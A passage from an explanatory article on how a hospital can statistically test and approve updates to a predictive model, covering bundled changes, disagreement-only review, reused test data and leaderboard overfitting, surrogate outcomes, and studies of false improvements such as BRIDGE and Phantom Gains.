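But the hospital can leave out a change without proving that it is harmful. If it drops every change whose observed contribution is below zero after four rounds, it will drop the harmful change 92% of the time, the 1-point improvement 8% of the time, and either 2-point improvement almost never. Because the hospital used those outcomes to choose the reduced bundle, it has to test that bundle on new ones. With a gain of 5 points and a disagreement rate of 30%, the test takes 740 outcomes, or two more rounds. The total is six rounds, two more than accepting the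 bundle as it is and seven fewer than proving a 1-point change alone.

A full factorial comparison tests every combination of changes. Four changes that can each be on or off make 16 combinations, including the current version. On a website, each user normally sees only one combination, so the number of users per combination falls quickly as changes are added. The job site Indeed needed 32 groups to test the color, size and boldness of salary information, and ten choices with two options each would need 1,024. Hosseini recommends concentrating on combinations of two or three experiments.

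The hospital can run all 16 versions for every patient without dividing patients into groups, but it must split its error budget among the 15 possible replacements. The 4-point bundle then needs about 3,160 outcomes, or seven rounds, instead of 1,544. That is a lot of data if the hospital only wants to find one bad change, since the four reduced versions are usually enough for that.

### Smaller groups and larger disruptions

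Bundling makes subgroup checks much weaker. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients. If the hospital tests a single 1-point change for 13 rounds, it gets 650 outcomes from the group. With a disagreement rate of 10%, it can detect a change in the group's accuracy as small as 3.1 points. Testing the bundle for four rounds yields only 200 outcomes from the group, and the disagreement rate is 40%, so the hospital can detect only changes of about 11 points or more.

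So the bundle could make the model much worse for this group and still pass both the overall test and the subgroup check. A hospital that bundles changes should decide separately how many outcomes it needs from each important group, and keep the test running until it has them. To detect a 5-point change in this group, it would need about 990 of the group's outcomes. Collecting them would take 20 months, which would cancel the time saved by bundling.

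A large update is also more disruptive when it goes into use. The four-change bundle changes the prediction for 200 of the hospital's 500 monthly patients, compared with 50 for a single change. Nurses who have learned when to trust the old version would have to learn again. Some organisations limit how many predictions an update may change, which also limits how much they can bundle. However, a yearly update disrupts work only once a year, and staff can prepare for it.

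### What patients lose while changes wait

Patients do not benefit from a finished change until the whole bundle has been completed and tested. Suppose the developers complete one 1-point change every three months, and outcomes are known immediately. The fourth change is ready nine months after the first, and the bundle takes four more months to test, so the hospital adopts all four changes 13 months after the first was ready. If the hospital had adopted each change on completion, it would have classified about 170 more patients correctly by then.

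That comparison assumes the hospital already knew all four changes were good. If it had to prove each one separately, the first would also take 13 months, and the others would follow at 16, 19 and 22 months. Bundling therefore brings the other three forward without delaying the first. Over the whole period, it avoids about 90 errors compared with separate tests, even if each separate test has the full 5% allowance.

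The result is different if the first change is larger. A 2-point change needs only four months of testing on its own. If the hospital waits to bundle it with three later 1-point changes, the bundle goes into use after 11 months. During the extra seven months, the hospital misclassifies about 70 patients whom the first change would have helped. It should test that change immediately and bundle only the smaller ones.

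## The case for getting more information from each outcome

Each month the hospital looks up 500 outcomes to compare two versions, and about 450 of them add nothing because the versions agree. It also tests every new candidate on new outcomes, even when it already has thousands of old ones. People who hold the fourth view think the hospital could keep both its 5% test and its pace of updates if it stopped wasting outcomes like this. (The hospital's figures in this section are again calculations for the example.)

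How much it helps to get more information from each outcome depends on why outcomes are scarce. Sometimes experts must spend time determining them, as when neuro-radiologists read brain scans. Better statistical tests can save much of that time, but they help far less when the hospital is waiting for an outcome that has not happened yet.

### Test conditions in ease.ml/ci

Many software teams run automatic tests whenever a programmer changes the code, a practice called continuous integration. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system that does the same for predictive models. An organisation writes a condition using three quantities: the accuracy of the new version, the accuracy of the old one, and the share of predictions that differ between them. For example, it might require the new version to be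 at least 2 percentage points more accurate and to change at most 10% of the predictions.

The system calculates a confidence interval for each quantity. A candidate passes if the intervals clearly satisfy the condition and fails if they clearly violate it. The organisation decides in advance what happens to a candidate whose intervals do neither.

The simplest way to calculate the number of labels is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score between 0 and 1, however much it varies:

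n = ln(1/q) / (2t²)

Here *t* is the tolerance and *q* is the allowed chance of error. With a tolerance of 1 point and an allowed chance of error of 1 in 10,000, measuring the accuracy of one version takes just over 46,000 labels. If developers test 32 versions on the same labels and see each result, the number rises to about 157,000. These numbers are large partly because the allowed chance of error is so low, but even at the hospital's 5%, the formula gives about 15,000 labels for one version.

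Limiting how many predictions an update can change reduces the number of labels needed, because the difference between two versions' scores varies less when the versions rarely disagree. Using an inequality that takes this into account, Renggli and colleagues calculate that comparing 32 candidates with the current version requires about 29,000 labels if the developers do not see the results, and 67,000 if they do. With Hoeffding's inequality, the same comparisons would require about ten times as many.

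The organisation can also label only the cases on which the versions disagree. A single comparison then takes 2,188 labels. At five seconds per label, that is about three hours' work, so a team could test a new candidate every day.

This speed depends on having a large pool of cases ready to label. The 2,188 labels come from about 21,900 cases, which would take the hospital more than three and a half years to collect. Renggli and colleagues also assume the mix of cases stays the same.

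They tried the system on eight successive models from a competition to detect emotions in text messages. With a tolerance of 2 points, Hoeffding's inequality required 44,268 labels. Because no model changed more than 10% of its predecessor's predictions, the competition's 5,509 test messages were enough for two of the three conditions. The third, which let the developer see each result, needed a tolerance of 2.2 points. All three conditions kept the seventh model and rejected the eighth, in line with the models' accuracy on the test messages.

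### Reviewing only the disagreements

With its usual standards, the hospital needs 6,181 patients to confirm a 1-point gain, and the versions disagree on about 618 of them. If a doctor has to read each patient's notes for ten minutes to establish the outcome, reviewing everyone would take about 1,030 hours. Reviewing only the disagreements would give the same result in about 103 hours.

Sensitivity is harder to measure this way, because it depends on how many patients deteriorated, including those nobody reviewed. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* estimates that number by multiplying the sample size by an assumed event rate. It also assumes that the old version's known performance still holds. Suppose the hospital runs both versions on 6,000 patients, and the candidate finds 12 more of those who deteriorate. If 10% of patients deteriorate, its sensitivity is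 2 points higher. If 5% do, the gain is 4 points. The hospital could check the assumed rate by also reviewing a small random sample of the agreements.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that this method has reduced the number of reviews by more than 90%. It also shows how to approve some updates without reviewing any outcomes.

### Certifying that an update does little harm

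Balachandran's protocol, DISCERN, uses the fact that a candidate can lose accuracy only where it disagrees with the current version. If the two disagree on 0.5% of patients, the candidate can be at most 0.5 points less accurate, even if it is wrong about every one of those patients. At the hospital, the protocol would work as follows:

1. The hospital chooses a tolerance *ε*, such as 1 point, and runs both versions on incoming patients.
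2. It keeps a running upper limit on the disagreement rate. If the limit falls below *ε*, the hospital certifies the candidate without looking up any outcomes.
3. Otherwise, it looks up the outcomes of a random sample of the disagreements. If a disagreement had a one-in-two chance of selection, its outcome counts double, which keeps the estimate unbiased.
4. After each patient, the hospital updates a confidence interval for the candidate's loss of accuracy. If the whole interval is below *ε*, it certifies the candidate. If the whole interval is above zero, it raises an alarm that the candidate is worse.

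These intervals remain valid under constant checking, so the hospital can stop as soon as it has an answer. It can also review some kinds of disagreement more often than others, such as those another model marks as suspicious. But it has to choose which cases to review before anyone knows their outcomes. If staff review cases because the patients did badly, the sample is biased and the guarantee no longer holds.

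The second step can be very quick because it needs no outcomes. If the hospital runs both versions on 300 recent patients and finds no disagreements, it can be about 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below 1%. This step suits changes meant to leave predictions unchanged, such as making a model cheaper to run. It does not help with the January candidate, which disagrees with the current version on 10% of patients.

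A low disagreement rate also doesn't rule out a much larger change in sensitivity. Suppose 10% of patients deteriorate and a candidate changes 0.5% of predictions. If every change is a deterioration that the current model caught and the candidate misses, sensitivity falls by 5 percentage points.

When the second step fails, the number of patients needed is roughly proportional to *ψ*/*ε*². Only a share *ψ* of them are disagreements, so reviewing only the disagreements requires a number of reviews proportional to *ψ*²/*ε*². Balachandran proves that no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. With *ψ* at 10% and *ε* at 1 percentage point, the two expressions are 1,000 and 100, so reviewing only disagreements avoids nine in ten reviews.

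The next table gives actual numbers for a single planned test at the hospital's usual standards. It assumes the candidate is exactly as accurate as the current version and the hospital wants to show that the candidate is less than 1 point worse.

| Disagreement rate | Patients needed | Monthly rounds | Reviews if only disagreements count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,236 | 3 | 25 |
| 5% | 3,090 | 7 | 155 |
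| 10% | 6,180 | 13 | 618 |
| 20% | 12,360 | 25 | 2,472 |

Balachandran tested DISCERN on 715 pairs of old and new versions with a known difference in accuracy. With a 1-point tolerance, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels. In another 163 audits, the two versions disagreed too often for that, and DISCERN certified the updates with a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labeling every case. It raised no false alarms in 2,406 audits of versions that were no worse. Within 5,000 cases, it caught 98.6% of the updates that were at least 2 points worse.

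Most of these updates were much milder than the hospital's. Retraining with a different random seed, for example, typically changed almost no predictions. The number of labels rose in proportion to the disagreement rate, and would reach about 2,000 at a rate of 10% if the trend held. The trend also implies that at least 20,000 cases had to arrive before DISCERN could certify an update. That would take the hospital 40 months, compared with 13 months for the single planned test in the table. DISCERN needs more cases partly because its intervals are very cautious. They missed the true value in 0.02% of runs, when the limit was 5%.

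The intervals were less reliable when the data changed during an audit. They missed the true value in 6.4% of runs with gradual drift and in 15.9% with sudden bursts of change. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced these error rates to 0.01% and 6.5%, measured as a share of the periods between restarts. At the hospital, 2,000 cases would be four months of patients, too few to certify a 1-point tolerance when the versions disagree on 10% of cases.

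A DISCERN certificate means only that the candidate is not worse by *ε* or more. The same interval could in principle show that a candidate is better, but Balachandran does not test this. Sharing one error budget among all future updates limits the chance of ever issuing a false certificate. Balachandran argues that it also rules out bio-creep, but the small losses that true certificates allow can still add up unless the hospital also compares each candidate with older versions.

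### Why old outcomes wear out

An organisation can also get more from its outcomes by reusing them to test later candidates, although developers may then fit those candidates to the test patients. Even pass-or-fail results give them enough information to do this. Suppose a developer submits 100 sets of coin-flip predictions for the same 500 patients and learns only whether each set was right more than half the time. The developer then combines the successful sets by majority vote. The combined predictions will be right for about 60% of those 500 patients but only half of new patients. This is a simplified version of an attack that Blum and Hardt (2015) used in *The Ladder* to test competition leaderboards.

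One defense is to count every way the developer could have reached the current candidate. After 32 pass-or-fail results, there are 2³² possible histories, and each could have led to a different candidate, so Renggli and colleagues divide the allowed chance of error by 2³². The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of histories, so with a 1-point tolerance, each extra test adds about 3,500 labels.

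The same paper describes an option that needs fewer labels, in which the organisation replaces its test data as soon as a candidate passes. The developers have then seen only failures on the current data, so there is just one possible history of results before each test, and 32 tests take about 63,000 labels instead of 157,000. The developers can use the old test data to build their next models.

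Reusing outcomes could save the hospital a lot of data. Suppose it wants to test 15 candidates, one after another, with 80% power to confirm a 2-point gain in each and a 5% total chance of false approval. It needs about 47,300 patients if it tests each candidate on separate outcomes, but only about 7,600 if it reuses one set, even after allowing for every possible history.

### The Ladder

Organisers of machine-learning competitions faced this problem early. On Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions, teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt's Ladder method publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin.

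Suppose the lowest error rate so far is 20% and the margin is 1 point. If a team submits a model with an error rate of 19.5%, the leaderboard still displays 20%. If the error rate is 18.8%, it displays 19%, because the Ladder also rounds the score. An error rate can fall by a full point at most 100 times, so the leaderboard reveals little information however many models the teams submit. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the underlying idea, that researchers care only whether a model improved on the previous best, the leaderboard principle.

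In theory, the possible error on an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while under the Ladder it grows much more slowly, with a power of the logarithm of that number. But when Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly changed, because the teams had done little overfitting.

The Ladder's protection is weaker when developers see several measures. A hospital might, for example, report sensitivity, specificity and results for subgroups. A candidate then has many ways to set a record, and each record reveals more about the test data. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, simulated attacks on four collections of test questions for language models. The attacker combined two existing models at random and kept the combinations that seemed to work. In 95%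 of trials where the attacker saw scores for each task, the final system came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. This happened in 49% of trials where the attacker saw only an overall score.

Ordinary development seems to cause much less overfitting than deliberate attacks can. Developers had reused the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for years when researchers collected new ones. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11–14% on the new ImageNet images, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this to differences between the old and new images. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), models that improved on the old images mostly improved on the new ones too. Allouah and Duchi also leave open how often ordinary developers run into the problem they found. But these collections contain thousands of test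 images, and a hospital with a few hundred outcomes has less protection against overfitting.

### Recycling the error budget

Feng and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tested every change to a model on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so any change would make it worse. The developer tried 50 small changes and, whenever one passed, pushed the model further in the same direction. With an ordinary 10% test each time, the developer got at least one worse model approved in 75% of runs. By the end, the AUROC appeared from the tests to have risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. Some of these errors come from running 50 tests, so the 75% doesn't measure the effect of reuse alone.

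Dividing the error budget equally among all possible histories prevents this, but it makes approval very difficult. With 15 tests, there are 32,767 possible comparisons, and most of them will never happen. Feng and colleagues use graphical procedures to divide the budget more efficiently. Each possible test is a point on a diagram with its own share of the budget, and arrows show where that share goes if the test succeeds. In their simulations, 80% of the share goes to the next test. If that test fails, the one after it gets 80% of what remains, and so on. For example, when a test with a 4% share succeeds, the next test gets an extra 3.2%, and if that test fails, the one after it gets an extra 0.64%. The method can pass the share on because a correct approval uses up none of the budget for false ones.

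Two refinements take advantage of the similarity between candidates. Chance tends to shift the test results of models trained on nearly the same data in the same direction, so testing two such models adds less risk than testing two unrelated ones. The first refinement calculates this overlap for a run of failed candidates and relaxes the thresholds accordingly. In the second, the developer writes down an exact plan for future updates before testing begins. Candidates are easier to approve the closer they stay to this plan.

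In a second simulation, the developer had 800 test cases and 15 tests, and kept retraining a model as new data arrived. Every procedure limited the total chance of a wrong approval to 10%.

| Procedure | Average number of updates approved |
|---|---|
| Equal division (Bonferroni) | 2 |
| Recycling the budget | 4.5 |
| Recycling, allowing for similar candidates | 5 |
| Recycling, with a written plan | 5.5 |

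The final model had an average AUROC of 0.80 with the written plan and 0.75 with equal division. Most of the extra approvals came from recycling alone, which is also the simplest change to make.

Feng and colleagues found that the procedures ranked in the same order, with smaller differences, when they predicted low blood pressure in intensive care using 500 test admissions. Their first model was trained on only 40 admissions, so early updates brought large improvements. Any of these procedures would approve fewer updates to an established model if each update brought a 1-point gain.

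*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method that gives larger shares of the budget to early tests and to histories with few approvals. Of the 16,384 possible histories after 14 tests, only 14 contain exactly one approval. In the experiments, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies forest cover. Every round used the same 2,000 test cases.

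On average over 30 runs, REUSE approved 3.2 changes per run, all of them real improvements, and accuracy rose by 7.02 points. Equal division approved 1.3 changes and gained 2.35 points. A third rule, which simply adopted the best-looking change in each round, approved 13 changes per run. Almost one in five of these did not help, but accuracy still rose by 7.04 points. The false approvals therefore did little lasting damage, which supports the case for quick updates. Hospital staff, though, would have to get used to a new version after each change.

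Reusing the same outcomes still makes small gains harder to confirm over time. If the hospital used REUSE on a fixed set of 6,000 outcomes, the first candidate would need a gain of about 1.3 points to have a good chance of approval. The twelfth would need about 2.3 points if two earlier candidates had passed.

### Saving reviews without saving time

None of these methods can make an outcome happen sooner. If the hospital predicts one-year survival, confirming a 1-point gain on new patients takes 25 months whether staff review 6,181 outcomes or 618. If the hospital's own records capture outcomes automatically, as they do with readmissions, reviewing fewer of them saves almost nothing.

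Developers can test a later candidate immediately by reusing old outcomes, but the hospital must first collect those outcomes and keep them out of the training data, then replace them when its patients change. With a one-year outcome, even the newest patients in the test set arrived a year ago.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time before outcomes are available a "blind period". This period lasts several days for most credit-card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions. Meanwhile, an organisation can predict the missing outcomes or use earlier events in their place.

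### Filling in missing outcomes with predictions

Prediction-powered inference combines a small number of real outcomes with many predicted ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

estimate = λ × (average prediction for cases without outcomes) + average of (outcome − λ × prediction) for cases with outcomes

The number λ sets how much weight the predictions get. The second part of the formula corrects the first. If every prediction is 3 points too high, the error raises the first part and lowers the second by the same amount, so the estimate stays right on average.

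The reduction in real outcomes needed depends on the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes, which *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses to plan sample sizes. When an organisation has a very large number of predicted outcomes, it needs a quarter fewer real ones if the correlation is 0.5 and about four-fifths fewer if it is 0.9.

Poor predictions can make the estimate worse than using real outcomes alone. An organisation usually has to choose λ from the same data, which adds some random error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the method therefore helps only when the correlation is high enough for the sample size. If the correlation is zero, the method always does worse.

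Good predictions are especially hard to find for comparing two versions, because the hospital needs to predict which version is right when they disagree. If it uses the candidate to fill in the outcomes, the candidate will appear to be right in every disagreement, which is almost useless. If another model could reliably predict which version is right from the same information, the hospital could use that model instead of either version. The method is more promising when the extra predictions use later information, such as a patient's condition after three months.

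Balachandran compared the approaches on 29 harmless updates with disagreement rates between 1% and 20%. The median number of labels required was 2,098 for labeling every case, 2,845 for the prediction-powered method, and 70 for DISCERN. In that setup, even with perfect predictions, the prediction-powered method required at least as many labels as labeling every case. However, Balachandran had to adapt the method for continuous checking, and it might perform better in a single planned test.

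Some monitoring methods use no real outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) points out that these methods' guarantees depend on assumptions about the deployed model's calibration. Under such a method, a candidate that overstated its certainty could look more accurate than it was. The paper proposes adding a small number of real outcomes to avoid relying on these assumptions.

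### Early outcomes in place of late ones

A surrogate outcome is an earlier event that stands in for a later one. The hospital could judge its survival model by deaths within 30 days instead of deaths within a year. If the versions disagreed about 30-day deaths as often as about one-year deaths, the hospital could approve a candidate with a 4-point gain after two months instead of 13. Approving a candidate with a 1-point gain would still take 14 months, because the hospital would need as many patients as it would using one-year deaths.

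The best evidence for surrogates comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used the first 14 days of each experiment to predict the average result over 63 days. The predicted and actual 63-day results led to the same conclusion about statistical significance about 95% of the time. This overstates how well the method works, because about 79% of the actual results showed no significant effect, and a rule that always predicted no effect would have been right that often.

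Of the changes that Netflix would have launched on the 14-day evidence, 79% also succeeded at 63 days. Netflix would have launched 65% of the changes that succeeded at 63 days and none that proved significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the successes it missed. Two-week tests would let Netflix run up to four times as many experiments, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that faster testing is probably worthwhile. Their conclusion assumes that Netflix has enough further ideas of the same quality.

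Netflix's early measure has an advantage because the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average. In general, a surrogate works only if the change affects the later outcome entirely through the earlier one. A candidate model could be better than the current one at predicting deaths in the first month but worse at predicting deaths six months later. Under the 30-day measure, a correct warning about a later death would count as a false alarm. Early deaths are also rarer. If a third of the year's deaths happen in the first 30 days, the hospital needs three times as many patients to compare sensitivity with the same precision.

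*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that technology companies expect simple surrogates to be less suitable for rare, one-time events such as travel bookings, for radical changes to a product, and for cases where short-term engagement conflicts with revenue. The first two problems also apply to the hospital, because death is a one-time event and a rebuilt model or a large bundle of changes may not behave like earlier updates.

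The hospital could check a surrogate by scoring earlier versions on both 30-day and one-year deaths. Netflix had 1,098 test groups for this kind of check, while the hospital might have only a dozen old candidates. The hospital would be safer treating approval on 30-day deaths as provisional, keeping the previous version running in the background, and comparing the two again when the one-year outcomes arrive.

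## How often an apparent small gain is real

How strict an approval test needs to be depends largely on how many candidates are truly better than the current version, and the four views differ partly because their supporters expect different answers. (The hospital's figures in this section are again calculations for the example.)

### From good candidates to good approvals

Suppose the hospital tests 100 candidates, of which 20 are truly better than the current version. Its test has 80% power and a 5% chance of approving each of the others. On average it approves 16 of the 20 good candidates and four of the other 80, so 16 of its 20 approvals are good. With π as the share of good candidates and α as the chance of approving one that is no better, the general formula is

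share of approvals that are good = power × π / (power × π + α(1 − π))

With α at 5%, it gives these shares:

| Share of good candidates (π) | With 80% power | With 20% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% |

Even if a test approves at most 5% of candidates with no gain, far more than 5% of its approvals can therefore be false. The hospital's one-month test approves about 13% of candidates that gain 1 point and about 3% of those that gain nothing, roughly the same four-to-one ratio as in the last column. If a fifth of the candidates gain 1 point and the rest gain nothing, about half of the test's approvals are false.

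A less strict check would approve any candidate that wins more than half of the month's 50 disagreements. About 72% of candidates with a 1-point gain would pass, as would 44% of those with no gain. If four-fifths of the candidates have the 1-point gain, 87% of those approved would have it, compared with 29% if only a fifth do.

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, use the same reasoning to calculate how many "significant" improvements to websites are false. They acknowledge the objection that researchers rarely know π, but point out that a company with many past experiments can estimate it. Kohavi's (2022) slides for the paper list success rates of 33% at Microsoft, 15% at Bing, and 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. With 80% power and a 2.5% chance of approving a useless change, these rates imply that 5.9%, 15% and 22% of the apparent successes, respectively,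 are false. At the hospital's 5% limit, the 22% would rise to 36%. The success rates are rough, because companies count successes differently and never learn the true number.

The formula gives an average over all approvals, and candidates that barely pass are less likely to be good than those that pass easily. If a fifth of the hospital's candidates gain 1 point and the rest gain nothing, a candidate with 32 wins has a 44% chance of being good, and one with 38 wins has a 73% chance. January's candidate, with 30 wins, has a 35% chance, but would have a 68% chance if half of the candidates were good.

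### Why approved updates look better than they are

A small test usually overstates the gain from an approved update, even when the update is truly better. To pass the one-month test, a candidate must win 32 of 50 disagreements, which is an observed gain of 2.8 points. A candidate with a true gain of 1 point can pass only if chance makes its observed gain nearly three times as large as its true gain. When such candidates pass, their observed gain averages 3.3 points.

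The exaggeration shrinks as power rises. With 6,181 outcomes, the same candidate passes four times in five, and when it does, its observed gain averages about 1.14 points. A hospital that wants to know how much an approved update helped should therefore measure the gain again on outcomes that were not used to approve it.

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer discuss an extreme case from a website that publishes test results. Three of 82 visitors to the old page responded, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to the new one, an apparent improvement of 337%. The test had only about 3% power to detect a realistic effect. Even if a third of such ideas worked, there would be a 63% chance that this result was false.

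Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, ran eight experiments to retest four popular website changes, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users per experiment. In all eight, the effect was much smaller than earlier reports claimed. Only two showed a significant effect in the expected direction, and one showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The researchers think many of the earlier estimates came from tests with less than 50% power.

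Research on medical AI has a similar weakness. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025) estimates the probability that reported model rankings are due to chance, based partly on how closely the models' predictions agree. More than 80% of the papers it examined claimed that a new method beat existing ones. In 86% of the image classification papers, the probability that this claim was false exceeded 5%. The evidence for those claims was therefore weaker than the usual standard, though this does not mean they were all false.

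### False improvements in the BRIDGE study

The most direct evidence on model updates comes from Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, which covers 9,880 decisions about whether to accept an update. For each dataset, Sunaryono first set aside a "locked reference", a group of cases used only to check whether an accepted update was truly better. Most trials used 630 other cases to train the models and 1,800 more to choose and judge an update.

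The current version was a model built from many small decision trees, with a standard alert threshold of 0.5. For yes-or-no predictions, the developer could choose among 173 candidates, which changed the threshold or blended the model with two others. Under the "naive rule", the developer picked the candidate that scored best on the 1,800 cases and accepted it if it beat the current version on those same cases by any margin.

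Sunaryono calls an accepted update a false improvement if it scores no better than the current version on the locked reference. Most comparisons used weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many cases of each class a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. The main clinical comparison used net benefit, with one correct alert offsetting four false alarms.

Under the naive rule, between 12.5% and 25.6% of accepted updates were false improvements, depending on the collection of datasets. The share was 38% to 64% for apparent gains of half a point or less, and 0% to 4% for apparent gains above 2 points. None of the 726 accepted updates with an apparent gain above 5 points was false.

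These thresholds do not apply directly to the hospital, because it has fewer outcomes. If two versions disagree on 10% of cases, a 2-point gain on 500 outcomes is about as strong evidence as a gain of just over 1 point on 1,800. In the first collection, 36% of accepted updates with an apparent gain of at most 1 point were false.

### What a stricter gate refuses

Sunaryono's alternative, the BRIDGE gate, needs no extra outcomes. It works as follows:

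1. It divides the 1,800 cases into three equal parts. It chooses a candidate on two parts and judges it on the third, then repeats this until each part has served once as the judge. This step is called cross-fitting.
2. It combines the three sets of judgments and draws 20,000 random samples from them, a method called bootstrapping. The spread of the results shows how much the gain could vary by chance.
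3. It accepts an update only if the gain exceeds a margin of 0.5 points in 95% of those samples.
4. If the update passes, it chooses the final candidate again using all 1,800 cases.

The table compares the two rules. The last two columns are calculations from Sunaryono's results.

| Collection | Naive rule: accepted (false) | BRIDGE: accepted (false) | True improvements BRIDGE refused | Share of the naive rule's total gain that BRIDGE kept |
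|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 1,064 (19.1%) | 284 (1.1%) | 580 of 861 | 66% |
| 1,400 synthetic tasks | 1,323 (20.7%) | 475 (1.7%) | 582 of 1,049 | 75% |
| 12 clinical tasks | 2,266 (20.0%) | 1,199 (0%) | 614 of 1,813 | 94% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 3,562 (12.5%) | 1,113 (0.5%) | 2,010 of 3,117 | 65% |
| 14 further public datasets | 1,236 (25.6%) | 192 (1.0%) | 729 of 919 | 49% |

The gate blocked nearly all the false improvements, but it also blocked 58% of the true ones, or about 2.7 true improvements for each false one. Many of the blocked true improvements were small, but a little more than half were larger than the 0.5-point margin.

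The naive rule's total gain was higher in every collection, even after subtracting the harm from its mistakes. The updates that only the naive rule accepted improved the score by about 0.3 to 0.7 points on average, counting the false ones. An organisation that can switch versions with almost no effort or expense would have done better to accept them, as the expected-value rule implies. But the naive rule also replaced the model almost three times as often. At the hospital, half a point of accuracy is two or three more correct classifications a month, and an average gain of that size may not be worth it if each switch means retraining staff.

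A somewhat looser gate might be a good compromise. Without the 0.5-point margin, BRIDGE accepted 138 more true improvements in the first collection and only nine more false ones. But on the yes-or-no datasets in the last collection, removing the margin raised the share of false improvements from 1.2% to 8.9%.

Another option is a test that also uses separate cases for choosing and judging, but has no margin. In the first collection, it accepted 341 true improvements and eight false ones, while BRIDGE accepted 281 true improvements and three false ones.

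### How far the BRIDGE results apply elsewhere

The current versions in the study were easy to improve. In 72% to 84% of the decisions, the naive rule accepted a truly better candidate, partly because nobody had adjusted the standard threshold to the measure in use. A hospital that has tuned its model for years should expect a smaller share of its candidates to be good, and therefore more of its small apparent gains to be false.

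The share of false improvements also depends on the measure. On the same 12 clinical tasks, the naive rule's share was 23.6% for weighted F1, 20.0% for the main net-benefit measure and 0.3% for balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. When the standard threshold performs poorly on a measure, almost any lower threshold improves the result. A true improvement can still be unwelcome. The clinical updates that BRIDGE accepted raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000 on average, adding about 91 correct alerts and 197 false alarms.

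The naive rule is weaker than the hospital's procedure in one respect, because it uses the same cases to choose and judge a candidate. The hospital freezes its candidate first and tests it on new outcomes. In the first collection, though, reusing the cases inflated the apparent gain by only 0.34 points on average, which matters for very small gains but not for a gain of 2 points.

Six of the 11 new datasets had locked references of only 468 to 1,143 cases, too few to tell reliably whether a very small gain was real. Small references probably do not explain the main result, however, because the naive rule's share of false improvements was about the same on the synthetic tasks, which had 100,000 reference cases each.

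The clinical evidence is less certain than its 2,400 decisions suggest. All of the false improvements came from two American health surveys, and when Sunaryono treated the six data sources as the units of analysis, the difference between the rules was no longer statistically significant. Sunaryono also designed this comparison after an earlier one, which used weighted F1 on the same tasks, had failed one of its planned checks.

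### What a frozen model appears to learn

The formula for good approvals also depends on α, the chance that a candidate with no gain passes. An organisation usually takes α from its statistical test, but faults in the testing process can make the real figure higher. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much improvement their own process showed when nothing had changed.

Xu and colleagues studied language models that train on their own answers to mathematics problems. Researchers often judge such training by counting the problems a model newly solves and those it can no longer solve. Xu and colleagues ran the same evaluation on a frozen copy of the original model, Qwen3-8B. They collected one answer to each of 200 problems, then repeated the process, and the frozen model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine.

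The model had not changed, but its answers depended slightly on which other requests the computer was processing at the same time. In a separate check, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed when the computer handled many requests together, compared with four when it handled them one at a time. Scoring each problem by its success rate over 128 answers removed almost all of these false changes.

Another common measure counts problems that the original model never solved in 128 attempts but the trained model solved at least once. By this measure, the frozen model "gained" seven of 25 difficult problems. Requiring two correct answers removed all seven, but over 110 comparisons of the frozen model with itself, this stricter rule still counted 5.8% of the unsolved problems as gains. A single check of the false-gain rate can therefore be misleading.

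Xu and colleagues then combined 11 evaluations of the original model and tested each problem against that larger baseline. With this method, they found no gains in any of the 11 checks on the frozen model. They found gains on 36 of 60 problems after one training run on answers from a stronger model, and on 19 after one training run on the model's own majority answers.

The second kind of training was also unreliable. Three runs that differed only in their random starting point changed average accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. A team that had tried only the first run might have concluded that the method works. One good candidate is therefore weak evidence that the next one from the same method will be good.

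A hospital could run a similar check by retraining its current model on the same data with different random starting points, then submitting the retrained models as if they were real candidates. If many more than 5% passed, the hospital would have reason to suspect its testing process.

### A record of past candidates

Evidence from websites, public datasets and language models gives only a rough idea of how many of one hospital's candidate updates are good. To find out, the hospital would need to keep a frozen copy of each candidate, including those it refused, along with the version it was meant to replace and its apparent gain when tested. The hospital could later run both versions on the same new patients and compare them again.

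The hospital needs data on refused candidates because the approved ones show only how many bad updates got through, not how many good updates it refused or what share of all candidates was good. It needs later outcomes because the ones it used to make its decisions overstate the performance of approved candidates and understate that of refused ones.

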